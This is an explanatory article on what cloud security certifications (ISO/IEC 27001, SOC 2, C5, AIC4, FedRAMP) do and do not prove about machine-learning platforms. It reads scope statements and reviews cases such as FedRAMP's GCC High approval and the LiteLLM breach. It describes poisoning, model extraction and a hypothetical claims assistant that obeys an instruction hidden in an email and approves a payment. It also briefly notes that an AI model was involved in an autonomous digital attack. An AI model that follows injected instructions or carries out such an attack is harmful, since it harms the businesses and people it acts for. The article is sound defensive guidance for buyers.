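# Security certification of machine-learning platforms: what it covers, what it misses and how often to renew it

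## What a machine-learning platform and a security certificate are

A machine-learning platform is a cloud service on which customers train, adapt, store or call machine-learning models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells two large ones, Bedrock and SageMaker AI. Microsoft sells Azure AI, and Google sells the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Providers offer security certificates for such platforms, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says that law or contract requires certification in some industries. Most certificates follow rules written for cloud software in general, so a buyer has to decide what a certificate proves about the models, as opposed to the buildings, servers and staff around them.

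In the broad everyday sense, a certificate is any outside statement that a service meets a scheme, including audit reports and government authorizations. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines a scheme as a set of rules that fixes what an assessment covers, which requirements apply and how to check them. Many of those requirements are controls, or safeguards, such as restricting who can read stored data. A baseline is the minimum set of controls for a given level of risk. The assessor is the independent body that examines the service, and the scope is the set of systems, services and processes the certificate applies to.

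### The parts of a platform and who controls them

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the name "shared responsibility". The division runs through every part of a platform.

The data store holds training data and any documents a model may look up. The provider protects the disks and the network around them. In *Data protection*, AWS leaves control of the content and the security settings to the customer. A provider can therefore meet its obligations even if the customer lets fifty people edit the training data.

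A training job reads the data and adjusts the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. On Azure, according to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, the provider manages the computers and training environments, while the customer chooses the model and does the fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a particular use). Responsibility for the software inside the job is also divided. Google Cloud supplies ready-made packages in which jobs run and issues new versions as vulnerabilities are found. The customer has to set the service to use the latest version or upgrade by hand, so a job can run on an old and vulnerable package even if the platform has a clean certificate.

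The model registry stores finished models and their versions, and applications load models from it. The provider secures the storage, and the customer decides who may add or replace a model. If the provider owns the model and the customer only calls it, the weights normally stay with the provider, and the customer has to trust a registry it cannot inspect.

The serving endpoint is the network address where an application sends inputs and receives the model's outputs. The provider hosts the model and may add filters. For example, Microsoft builds a safety system into its Azure OpenAI Service. The customer writes the prompts and the application code, and decides who may use the application.

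Connected tools are the databases, plugins and other programs that a model can use to look things up or take actions. On a development platform, the customer configures them and is responsible for the result. In a finished product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft governs the plugins and the rest of the application.

According to Microsoft, whoever performs a task is usually responsible for its security. A company that buys a finished assistant leaves most of the work to the provider but remains responsible for accounts, access and reviewing outputs. A company that fine-tunes its own model is responsible for much more.

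Certificates follow the same division. According to *Configure security in Amazon SageMaker AI*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which outside auditors regularly test, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. Nobody examines the customer's share unless the customer arranges it. The provider's share can also have gaps in coverage, because a certificate covers only what is in its scope, and AWS keeps a separate list of covered services for each compliance programme. Features of a single platform can also differ in the protections they support. In a table of four security controls, Google Cloud lists all four for its main machine-learning platform, two for its Vector Search feature, and one for its RAG Engine, which fetches documents for a model to use.

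### Attacks that work through the model

A model-specific threat is an attack that works through a model's training data, weights, inputs or outputs. Three such threats come up in any platform assessment.

- **Poisoning** means changing training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. The change enters through the data store or the training job, and its effect may stay hidden until a particular input sets it off.
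- **Extraction** means using a model's answers to copy its abilities, parameters or training data. The attacker works through the serving endpoint, sometimes as a paying customer, so locking up the stored weights does not prevent it.
- **Prompt injection** means placing text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The text may sit in an email or a web page that a connected tool fetches, in which case the attacker needs no account on the platform.

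Testers often report a model's resistance as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. Microsoft refers customers to several public catalogues for longer lists of attacks. These include ATLAS, from the American research organisation MITRE, and the "top 10" lists from OWASP, a software-security community.

### What an assessor can examine

In ISO/IEC vocabulary, the object of an assessment may be a product, a process, a service, an organisation or a combination of these. For a machine-learning platform, it helps to separate the provider's management process, its controls and the product's behaviour.

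An assessor of the management process asks how the organisation finds risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects failures. The best-known basis for this assessment is ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A pass is a finding about the organisation, so the British Standards Institution, which certifies companies against management standards, forbids clients to put its management-system mark on products (BSI, *Management System Standard Certification*). Product certification is separate, and the International Accreditation Forum describes it as verifying that a product, service or process itself meets requirements.

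An assessor of controls checks whether particular safeguards exist and operate, as in SOC 2, an American type of audit report on service providers. For a SageMaker feature that handles geographic data, AWS's *Configuration and Vulnerability Analysis in SageMaker geospatial* gives examples of what third parties have reviewed and certified: patching operating systems and databases, firewall configuration and disaster recovery. These safeguards are worth having, but none of them concerns what a model does with the text it receives.

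To learn how the product behaves, someone has to give it inputs, including hostile ones, and record the outputs. ISO/IEC calls this testing, which it defines as determining an object's characteristics according to a procedure.

Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on Bedrock that reads incoming emails, looks up policies and can approve small payments through a connected tool. The provider's management process passes its audit, and so do the controls. The servers are patched, the data is encrypted, and only the assistant and a few staff can reach the payment tool. Then an email arrives with an instruction to the model hidden in its text, and the assistant approves a claim that it should have refused. Every audited control worked, since the email came in through the proper channel, the assistant had permission to make the payment, and the log recorded it. The assistant failed because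 of how the model handled the text, which neither audit had measured.

AWS explains in *Prompt injection security* that it secures the data centres, the network and the Bedrock service, while customers must prevent prompt injection in their own applications. It compares this to a database service, where the vendor supplies a secure engine but the customer must write code that stops a user's input from running as a database command. AWS recommends checking inputs, keeping permissions narrow and testing regularly, and it offers a filter, Bedrock Guardrails, that customers can attach to their applications. Because customers have to set up these protections themselves, the provider's certificate is no evidence that any of them are in place.

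A scheme could narrow the gap by requiring the provider to test for prompt injection. An audit would then establish that the provider ran the tests, but not whether the results were good enough for the insurer, whose prompts and payment tool were not part of them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) makes a similar point in its guidance to the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), which adds AI criteria to C5, the office's general catalogue for cloud services. The guidance warns that an audit report does not by itself show that a service's robustness or performance suits the buyer's application, and it describes how far anyone can audit robustness as an open question. The office has stopped updating AIC4 while international work on test methods continues, so its view of robustness audits may be out of date, but its warning about the buyer's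 application does not depend on the state of testing.

### Who issues a certificate

ISO/IEC defines an attestation as a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met. *Attestation*, from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces this definition and includes a note that such a statement does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party, so under these definitions every certification is also an attestation. In commerce, the two words usually refer to different documents with different signatories.

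A certification body, often a private company, issues a certificate in the narrow sense after checking an organisation or product against a standard. ISO publishes standards but does not issue certificates, so any claim to be "certified by ISO" is false. An accreditation body may confirm that the certification body is competent. Accreditation is optional, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. If the certification body is accredited, a buyer can look up the certificate in IAF CertSearch, a public database.

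Accountants use "attestation" for an examination that ends in a professional opinion. A licensed public accountant signs a SOC 2 report, and Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, writes in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that it "is not a certification". An engagement can cover anything from one to all five of the institute's criteria (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), so two companies with SOC 2 reports may have gone through quite different examinations. Pawlicki also describes software vendors who allegedly promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports for accountants who did none of the work. She thinks most reports are sound. Still, a buyer should read the report and check who signed it.

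A government authorization is a decision by officials to let a system run, knowing the risks that remain. In the United States, the federal programme FedRAMP certifies cloud services and gives agencies reusable evidence about them. Each agency then issues its own Authorization to Operate, which, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, applies to the agency's system and its use of the cloud service. FedRAMP used to call its own approval an "authorization" too. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the programme changed the word that year because far too many people thought the approval meant that risk had been accepted for the whole government. Private buyers can also wrongly assume that someone else has accepted the risk for them.

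A government can also write the criteria without overseeing the audits. For AIC4, BSI does not choose the auditors or review their reports, and there is no procedure for certifying a provider against the catalogue. Buyers have to judge for themselves whether the auditor is independent and the report is complete.

Each of these documents describes a service as an assessor found it, but the service can change afterwards. A material change is one large enough to put an earlier assessment in doubt, and it can happen at any time while a certificate is valid. The renewal interval is the time between full independent assessments, commonly a year. Pawlicki recommends a year for SOC work, and FedRAMP (2026) defines its independent assessments as typically annual.

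### How far a scheme deals with a threat

General controls give some protection against model-specific threats. For instance, restricting who can change stored data makes poisoning harder. *COSAiS Use Cases*, from the American standards agency NIST, treats the agency's general catalogue of controls as a common foundation for AI systems, which organisations can modify or supplement for particular risks. But a rule about access to data may have nothing to do with prompt injection. Buyers need to record this difference, and a coverage grade does so for one scheme and one threat at a time.

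| Coverage grade | What the scheme contains | What this could look like for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing on the threat | Rules on passwords, patches and backups only |
| Mentioned | The threat by name, with no duty to act | An annex that lists prompt injection among possible risks |
| Required | A duty to have a control | A rule that the provider must protect the model against hostile text |
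| Tested | A duty to have a control, and a check by an assessor that it works | Trial attacks by the assessor, with the attack success rate in the report |

For example, criterion SR-02 of AIC4 requires providers to consider AI-specific attacks in their risk management. BSI adds that they must put appropriate safeguards in place, including against attacks that extract data from a model.

The "tested" grade is easy to give too generously. An auditor can find out how many attacks a filter stops only by having someone try to get past it, not by confirming that it was switched on all year. The grade also describes the scheme, not the provider, so two platforms with the same certificate receive the same grade even if one is much harder to attack.

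## Reading what a general cloud certificate covers

Large cloud providers hold certificates under several general schemes. AWS, for example, reports on its services under ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, Germany's C5 and the American FedRAMP programme. The four schemes differ in who writes the criteria, what the assessor does and how much of the evidence a buyer can see. Under each, a buyer has to work out from the scope whether an assessor looked at the part of the platform that trains or serves models.

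### ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and C5:2026

To obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a company first decides which parts of its business to include. It assesses the risks to information in those parts, chooses controls to reduce them, and compares those controls with the 93 listed in an annex to the standard. The company records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it uses and why it left out the others. Auditors from a certification body read these documents, interview staff and sample records to check whether the company runs its system as the standard requires.

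The buyer receives a short certificate with the company's name, the edition of the standard and a description of the scope. Two certified companies can run different controls, because each starts from its own risk assessment. A provider that took prompt injection seriously may well have controls for it, but the certificate would not show them. The Statement of Applicability is more informative, but buyers usually have to ask for it.

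In a SOC 2 examination, a company describes its system and the controls it has chosen to meet the AICPA's criteria, and an accountant examines them. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, so it is much better evidence.

The accountant can give a clean opinion even if some tests failed, so the section on tests and results is worth reading. The system description sets out which services the report covers. The report also lists the controls that the accountant assumed customers would operate, and any subcontractors whose controls the accountant left out ("carved out"). If a start-up serves its models from another company's cloud, its SOC 2 report may exclude the data centres, in which case the buyer also needs the cloud company's report.

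AWS customers can download its SOC reports from the AWS Artifact portal, and anyone can read the SOC 3 report, a public summary, according to Tushar Jain, who manages compliance programmes at AWS. The list of services covered can change from one report to the next. AWS added 13 services in its autumn 2023 SOC reports, for a total of 171, so a buyer relying on the previous reports would have had an outdated list.

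Germany's Federal Office for Information Security writes the C5 criteria, and the latest edition is C5:2026. An independent auditor, usually an accountancy firm, examines the provider's controls and writes a Type 1 or Type 2 report, much as in SOC 2. The C5 criteria are more specific about what a cloud provider has to do than the SOC 2 criteria, which leave more of the choice to the company. As with AIC4, the office issues no certificates, so the buyer has to get the report from the provider. A buyer who needs an audit against the 2026 edition should check the report itself for the edition, because the date on a document such as AWS's C5 scope list, 13 January 2026, doesn't show which edition the auditor used.

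### FedRAMP's two routes and four classes

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, runs FedRAMP. The programme launched its current rules in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) set their expiry for the end of 2028. Providers can follow one of two routes, Rev5 or 20x.

Rev5 is the older route and takes its name from the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue of security controls. The provider documents how it meets each control on a list, and an assessor examines the controls. Some providers have a sponsoring agency, which must first complete its own Authorization to Operate. According to FedRAMP, Rev5 typically requires a provider to build a separate government version of its product, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. FedRAMP considers Rev5 best for providers that run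 their own data centres or want the highest class of certification. It plans to limit new Rev5 certifications to these providers by the end of 2027.

GSA announced the 20x route in March 2025. It relies on Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of results the provider must achieve. One reads, in full, "Logs are persistently reviewed and audited." The provider shows that it achieves each result, using continuous automated checks as far as possible. FedRAMP links nearly all the indicators to controls in the NIST catalogue, so the two routes require many of the same safeguards but different evidence.

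Certifications on both routes come in classes A to D. The table lists the uses for which FedRAMP presumes each class adequate and the requirements that FedRAMP (2026) sets for it. The control counts include "enhancements", which are numbered additions to a control.

| Class | Nearest old label | Presumed adequate for | Controls on the Rev5 list | Automated checks for each 20x indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
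| A | None | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses | No separate list | Optional |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems | 155 | At least 1, recommended |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | 322 | At least 2, required |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level | 409 | At least 4, required |

The impact level describes the harm an agency would suffer if it lost the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its information. The class describes how much evidence the provider has agreed to supply. FedRAMP stresses that the classes do not rank services by security, and notes that some companies with excellent security will pay only for Class A or B. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* adds that the classes align only loosely with the old low, moderate and high baselines. A buyer who picks a Class C platform over a Class B one therefore gets more evidence, but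 not necessarily a platform that is harder to attack.

A provider can obtain Class A certification by having a SOC 2 Type 2 report from the past twelve months and meeting a set of FedRAMP rules that includes seven of the Key Security Indicators. Examination by a FedRAMP assessor is optional. If a platform has both a SOC 2 report and a Class A certification, the certification may rest largely on the report, so a buyer should not count them as two independent examinations.

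For the other classes, the provider must supply evidence that each measure exists and works. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) gives the example of a firewall, where the provider confirms that the blocking rules are in place and then shows that they actually block traffic. The assessor must check both points at a technical level, in the underlying code if appropriate. FedRAMP tells assessors "don't simply review documentation or screenshots". Providers may use representative samples if they explain them.

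This rule is stricter than many buyers would expect from an audit, but it applies only to measures the provider documented to meet a FedRAMP requirement. For example, the assessor would have to check that a prompt-injection filter had its intended effect only if the provider had included the filter among those measures.

The result is a certification package with three main parts: an overview, a Security Decision Record and a report on the service's continuing operation. The Security Decision Record is the most useful part for judging a machine-learning platform. It covers how the provider meets each requirement and includes the assessor's summary of their work and findings.

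### What the Key Security Indicators leave out

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contains 46 indicators in ten groups. Eight cover the design of the cloud architecture, eight cover the configuration of the service, and six cover identity and access. Monitoring and logging has five, as does policy and inventory. Change management and recovery planning have four each, incident response has three, supply-chain risk has two, and staff education has one.

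None of the 46 mentions AI models, training data or prompts (the word "training" refers to employee courses). The control titles on the Rev5 lists do not mention them either. The closest is "Information Input Validation", which FedRAMP requires for Classes C and D. This is a general software control for checking that inputs have a valid form and content, so a buyer should not assume it covers hostile prompts.

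The indicators are worded broadly enough that a provider could apply several of them to the machine-learning parts of its platform. More than a third refer to "information resources", which can reasonably include stored training data or model weights. One indicator calls for cryptographic checks on the integrity of these resources. Such a check would detect a swapped weights file but not poisoning, because training on poisoned data still produces a genuine file. The two supply-chain indicators could also cover a model that the provider obtained from another company.

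The Security Decision Record should show whether a provider has done any of this, which a buyer cannot tell from the indicator list. It would help to ask for the entries on resource integrity, least privilege and supply-chain risk, and whether they cover weights, training data and outside models.

### How FedRAMP gives priority to AI services

FedRAMP has a separate policy on AI, but it concerns which services go to the front of the queue. From August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) gave priority to conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to:

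- offer features for large organisations, including single sign-on (one login for many systems), automated account management, access based on a person's role, and real-time analytics
- guarantee that it separates and protects each customer's data
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the government's Chief Information Officers Council
- be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule
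- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months

Only the guarantee on data concerns the model. Information a model gains from training on a customer's data must not leave that customer's environment without permission. This is a sensible condition that addresses one way training data could leak. But the criteria do not cover how the provider chose or protected its original training data, how easily an attacker could copy the model, or how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a document. An agency that reads that a service "received FedRAMP AI prioritization" learns mostly that other agencies wanted the service and that it was ready for the 20x process.

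Reviews under an earlier policy would have covered slightly more. GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) announced that the agency would look at model cards, which describe an AI service's intended uses and limitations, and would no longer use fixed benchmarks. FedRAMP removed that framework in January 2025, after the new administration rescinded a number of executive orders, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). A model card is not a security test, and the developer usually writes it, but it would have given reviewers a document about the model.

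In September 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise became the first service on the new priority list. FedScoop reported that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the second company to receive priority.

### AI services in FedRAMP in late 2026

In late October 2026, Perplexity became the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full 20x rules, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. OpenAI's Class C certification dates from the pilot that came before those rules. In early November, there were seven Class A certifications under 20x and no full ones in Class B or D. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process.

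| Service | Position in FedRAMP, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, full 20x |
| OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Class C, 20x pilot |
| Google Gemini for Government | Class B, 20x pilot |
| Anthropic Claude for Government | High, the old label for Class D |
| Anthropic's separate 20x listing | In preparation, not yet certified |
| Amazon Bedrock and SageMaker AI | Class C in AWS's US East/West regions, Class D in GovCloud |

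Whether Claude is FedRAMP certified depends on the product and on the company that hosts it. Anthropic describes Claude for Government as authorized at FedRAMP High, but its ordinary business product, Claude Enterprise, has no FedRAMP authorization. Agencies can also use Claude models at the High level through Bedrock in GovCloud, or through Google's Vertex platform with the Assured Workloads option. A separate Anthropic entry on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the programme's public catalogue, has the status "Not yet certified".

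The Marketplace also lists the number of agencies that have authorized each service. OpenAI's entry shows one authorization, and Perplexity's showed three in early November, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). These numbers are a poor guide to how much agencies use a service. FedRAMP believes agencies already use the pilot services widely but admits it lacks the data to show this.

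Providers add new models to these services while the certificates stay in place. OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to government users through the certified ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). A few weeks earlier, one of those models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. Anthropic had added its Fable 5.1 model to Claude for Government by 9 September (FedScoop, 2026, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*). To find out which model an assessor encountered, a buyer has to compare the assessment date with the release date.

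### How to read a scope statement

Where the scope appears depends on the scheme. For ISO/IEC 27001 it is on the certificate, often with a list of services on the provider's website. For SOC 2 and C5 it is in the system description, and for FedRAMP it is in the certification package, with a summary on the Marketplace. In each case, the reader needs to find the named service, the region, the model catalogue, the exclusions, the subcontractors and the customer's duties.

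Suppose a federal benefits agency wants to build a claims assistant on Bedrock with one of Anthropic's Claude models, and has decided it needs Class D. It can start with AWS's public list of services in scope for FedRAMP, updated on 11 November 2026.

The agency should look for the exact name of each service it will use, since similar names can belong to separate services. Amazon Bedrock and Bedrock AgentCore, which customers use to run AI agents, have separate rows. An assistant built on AgentCore would need a tick in both rows, and both have one. AWS counts all generally available features of a listed service as in scope unless it specifically excludes them, but it has them reviewed and tested "at the next opportunity for assessment". A new feature can therefore be in scope before an assessor has examined it. If the assistant depends on a recent feature, the agency should ask for the date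 of the assessment that included it.

Coverage also depends on the region. The list has one column for Class C in AWS's ordinary eastern and western US regions and another for Class D in GovCloud, a set of regions for government work. Bedrock has a tick in both columns, but Amazon Q Business, an assistant that answers questions about a company's documents, has one only for Class C. The region is easy to get wrong because a developer can select it in a settings file. If the claims assistant sends its requests to an ordinary region, the agency loses the Class D coverage it was relying on, even though the service has the same name.

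Checking the model catalogue takes more work because the list does not name any models. According to a footnote, the certification for Bedrock's "serverless" models (those AWS runs on demand, so customers manage no servers) includes secure transmission, the environment in which the model runs, access controls, encryption and monitoring, which are all protections around the model. Anthropic takes the same view of its own products, saying that FedRAMP certifies cloud services and that models are software components inside them. The agency should ask AWS which Claude versions are available in GovCloud, and it will need separate evidence of how those versions respond to attacks.

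Comparing a provider's lists for different schemes can reveal exclusions. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, dated June 2026, excludes Bedrock Marketplace from its Bedrock entry. Customers can use Marketplace to deploy models from many other suppliers. The C5 list has the same exclusion. The FedRAMP list does not, but its footnote covers only serverless models, so it is unclear whether Marketplace models are covered under FedRAMP. An agency that wants to use one should get a written answer from AWS first.

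The FedRAMP list puts AWS Marketplace, a general online store for software, under "FedRAMP Not Required", a column for services outside the certification boundary. Anthropic warns that its only product in that store is Claude Enterprise, which lacks FedRAMP authorization. An agency could therefore buy Claude through its existing AWS account and get a product that the AWS certification does not cover.

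The AWS list does not identify subcontractors either. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires the provider to include every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its security. A server that receives an agency's prompts handles such data. For each third-party resource that meets this test, the provider must document how and why it uses the resource and how it limits the risk. The rules do not require the third party to have its own certification. Since 2 November 2026, product pages on the FedRAMP Marketplace have had a "Third-Party Resources" tab that separates certified resources from the rest. For the claims assistant, the agency would want to know whether Anthropic only supplied the model weights or can also see prompts and outputs.

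The last item is the customer's share of the work. AWS leaves customers to decide what data to put into a service and whether the service suits that data. FedRAMP expects an agency's authorization to document what the agency configures and operates, and any extra controls its use of the service requires. For the claims assistant, the authorization should set out who can call the model, which tools the model can use, how large a payment it can approve, and which filters the agency has switched on.

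Some providers publish much more detail about their certified versions, and those details can change what a buyer can build. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* requires customers to send all API requests to a dedicated government address, which supports seven methods. The government version includes OpenAI's flagship GPT models but not its specialised models for images, speech, transcription or life science. Its web search uses stored pages, which may be out of date. An agency would have to redesign a prototype that it had tested with live search and speech on the commercial service.

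Software on the user's computer can fall outside a certificate's scope even if the service behind it is certified. FedRAMP excludes programs that a provider delivers for installation on agency systems and does not fully manage, which typically includes desktop and mobile apps. OpenAI offers a desktop app and a command-line tool for its government service, and the customer has to set up a special configuration for each. Agencies that use them should plan to assess the installed software themselves. According to OpenAI (2026), its Trust Portal contains the assessment scope, the division of responsibilities and the supporting evidence.

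## Judging how far a certificate predicts security

A certified service may be no safer than an uncertified one, even if the certificate covers exactly the service a buyer wants. Two comparisons of certified and uncertified organisations, one of consumer websites and one of British organisations, had opposite results, and neither covered machine-learning platforms. For cloud services, most of the evidence comes from individual cases, which can show how an assessment went wrong but not how often that happens.

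### Comparing certified and uncertified organisations

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from bodies that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one. He looked up about half a million of the most popular websites in the ratings published by SiteAdvisor, where he was on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware.

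| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy among certified sites | Untrustworthy among all other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail a test of trustworthiness in more ways.

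Edelman's explanation is adverse selection: if a seal is easy to get, dubious sites have the most reason to want one. He shows that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if

P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy),

which means that trustworthy sites must obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones do. In his data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. The problem grew over time. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman suggests that the respectable early members gave the seal a reputation that later members could exploit.

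TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study. It called its process rigorous and said that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful site had to change something first. TRUSTe and Edelman also measured different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy policies and didn't limit how much email a site could send, so a site could follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. A cloud buyer faces the same problem when a platform meets every control in its scheme but still acts on a hostile prompt.

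BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau. Its sites did better than average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, its sites appeared to do worse, but that difference was not significant either. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that lax certification fails than that strict certification works. Strict certification was also hard to sustain. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 privacy certificates and later closed the programme to new applicants.

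The British figures are far more favourable. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed scheme of basic technical controls against common online attacks. In the UK government's 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones. The government also uses this figure to promote the scheme in its overview, *Cyber Essentials scheme*. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had earlier reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy.

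These figures probably overstate the scheme's effect because of selection. According to The Record, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or less than 1%, had a certificate in February 2024. Those organisations were probably more careful than average before they were certified.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms are careful and have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, while the other 800 are careless and have a 5% chance. If 90 careful firms and 10 careless ones get a certificate that has no effect on claims, the certified firms will have a claim rate of 1.4%, which is 69% lower than the 4.5% rate among the others.

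The 80% figure compares holders of the same policy, which removes differences in what the insurance pays for but not in how careful the organisations are. Certified and uncertified holders may also be insured for different reasons. Many certification providers include free insurance with the certificate, so a certified organisation may have cover it never sought, while an uncertified one may have bought cover because it expected trouble.

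It is still reasonable to think that Cyber Essentials helps, because basic controls stop common attacks, but the size of the benefit is much less certain. The government or an insurer could measure it properly by offering free certification to randomly selected organisations and comparing their later claims with those of the rest.

### FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's GCC High

In December 2024, FedRAMP authorized GCC High, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data, although its reviewers were not confident they could judge the service's security. Dudley and Burke (2026) reconstructed the decision for the investigative newsroom ProPublica in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*.

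The Justice Department had approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use by early 2020, after an outside assessor and department staff evaluated it. FedRAMP's review began that April. The reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which trace data from server to server and mark where the provider encrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit, and without the diagrams the reviewers could not tell whether Microsoft was doing it properly.

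Microsoft objected that diagrams for every service would be too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, the company sent a paper about its encryption strategy that left out where along its path data was encrypted and decrypted. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

By October 2023, FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft. They still did not have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review. A new director restarted it in 2024 with a different team, which put the diagrams aside and tried to examine other evidence. The team got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, out of the many in GCC High. It found fundamental problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence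 in assessing the system’s overall security posture."

FedRAMP approved the service anyway, largely because agencies already depended on it. The Justice Department's decision had put GCC High on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "in process", and other agencies and defence contractors adopted it during the long review. Justice Department officials pressed FedRAMP to finish. In its summary, the team noted that a refusal would affect several agencies, and it saw more value in granting an authorization with conditions for continued oversight. FedRAMP added a cover report on the deficiencies and unknown risks, but an agency that checked only the Marketplace would have missed it.

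Microsoft disputes this account. Lorimer (2026), writing for the company in *Built on Trust*, called the reporting flawed and said GCC High had gone through a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review". He added that FedRAMP authorizations normally include plans for dealing with remaining problems. Microsoft also told ProPublica that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, that the company had shared the information in other ways, and that it had never received the team's final criticisms. It says it has met the conditions.

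The GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. A 2024 White House memo called for more, including rigorous reviews of providers' encryption. Leaving the decision to agencies is also a practical problem, because they often lack the staff to review a large cloud service thoroughly.

Much of the story comes from former reviewers who spoke anonymously, although the main findings also appear in internal documents. Dudley and Burke do not report a breach of GCC High, and a service can be secure even if its owner documents it badly. But a buyer would have been wrong to take the authorization to mean that FedRAMP had examined the whole service and found it sound.

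One of the unknown risks came to light in 2025, when Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain its government cloud systems, including GCC High. The department barred non-US citizens from such work unless it had granted a waiver. The security plan Microsoft submitted did not mention the engineers. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and it has since ended the practice.

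### Breaches of certified services

A FedRAMP authorization did not prevent a serious breach of GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud. In 2023, hackers working for the Chinese state broke into GCC and stole data and emails from senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

In March 2026, malware hit LiteLLM, an open-source project that lets developers call machine-learning models from many companies through one interface. According to TechInformed, the company behind LiteLLM said on its website that it was certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001.

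The relevant general control is managing software dependencies, the outside packages a product is built from. A company can approve specific versions, check where they came from and scan them before use. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) notes that SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on dependencies, but that malware can still get in. Even an honest Type 2 audit cannot rule out that an infected package will arrive after the audit ends.

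General controls should also catch other common flaws on machine-learning platforms. An assessor can check the separation between customers by trying to read one customer's data from another's account. A scan from outside the network should find a database left open to the internet. Software can search code for access keys published by mistake, and keys that expire quickly do less damage if they leak. A buyer can look for each of these tests in the assessor's report.

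Within a week of the attack, LiteLLM said it would seek both certifications again. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained the old ones with the help of Delve, a start-up that prepares companies for security audits. An anonymous author had just accused Delve of faking compliance, which cast suspicion on LiteLLM's certifications for a reason unrelated to the malware.

### The allegations against Delve

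The accuser, who worked for one of Delve's customers, published the claims in *Delve* under the name DeepDelver (2026). The most serious claim is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them. If so, customers received SOC 2 reports without a real audit.

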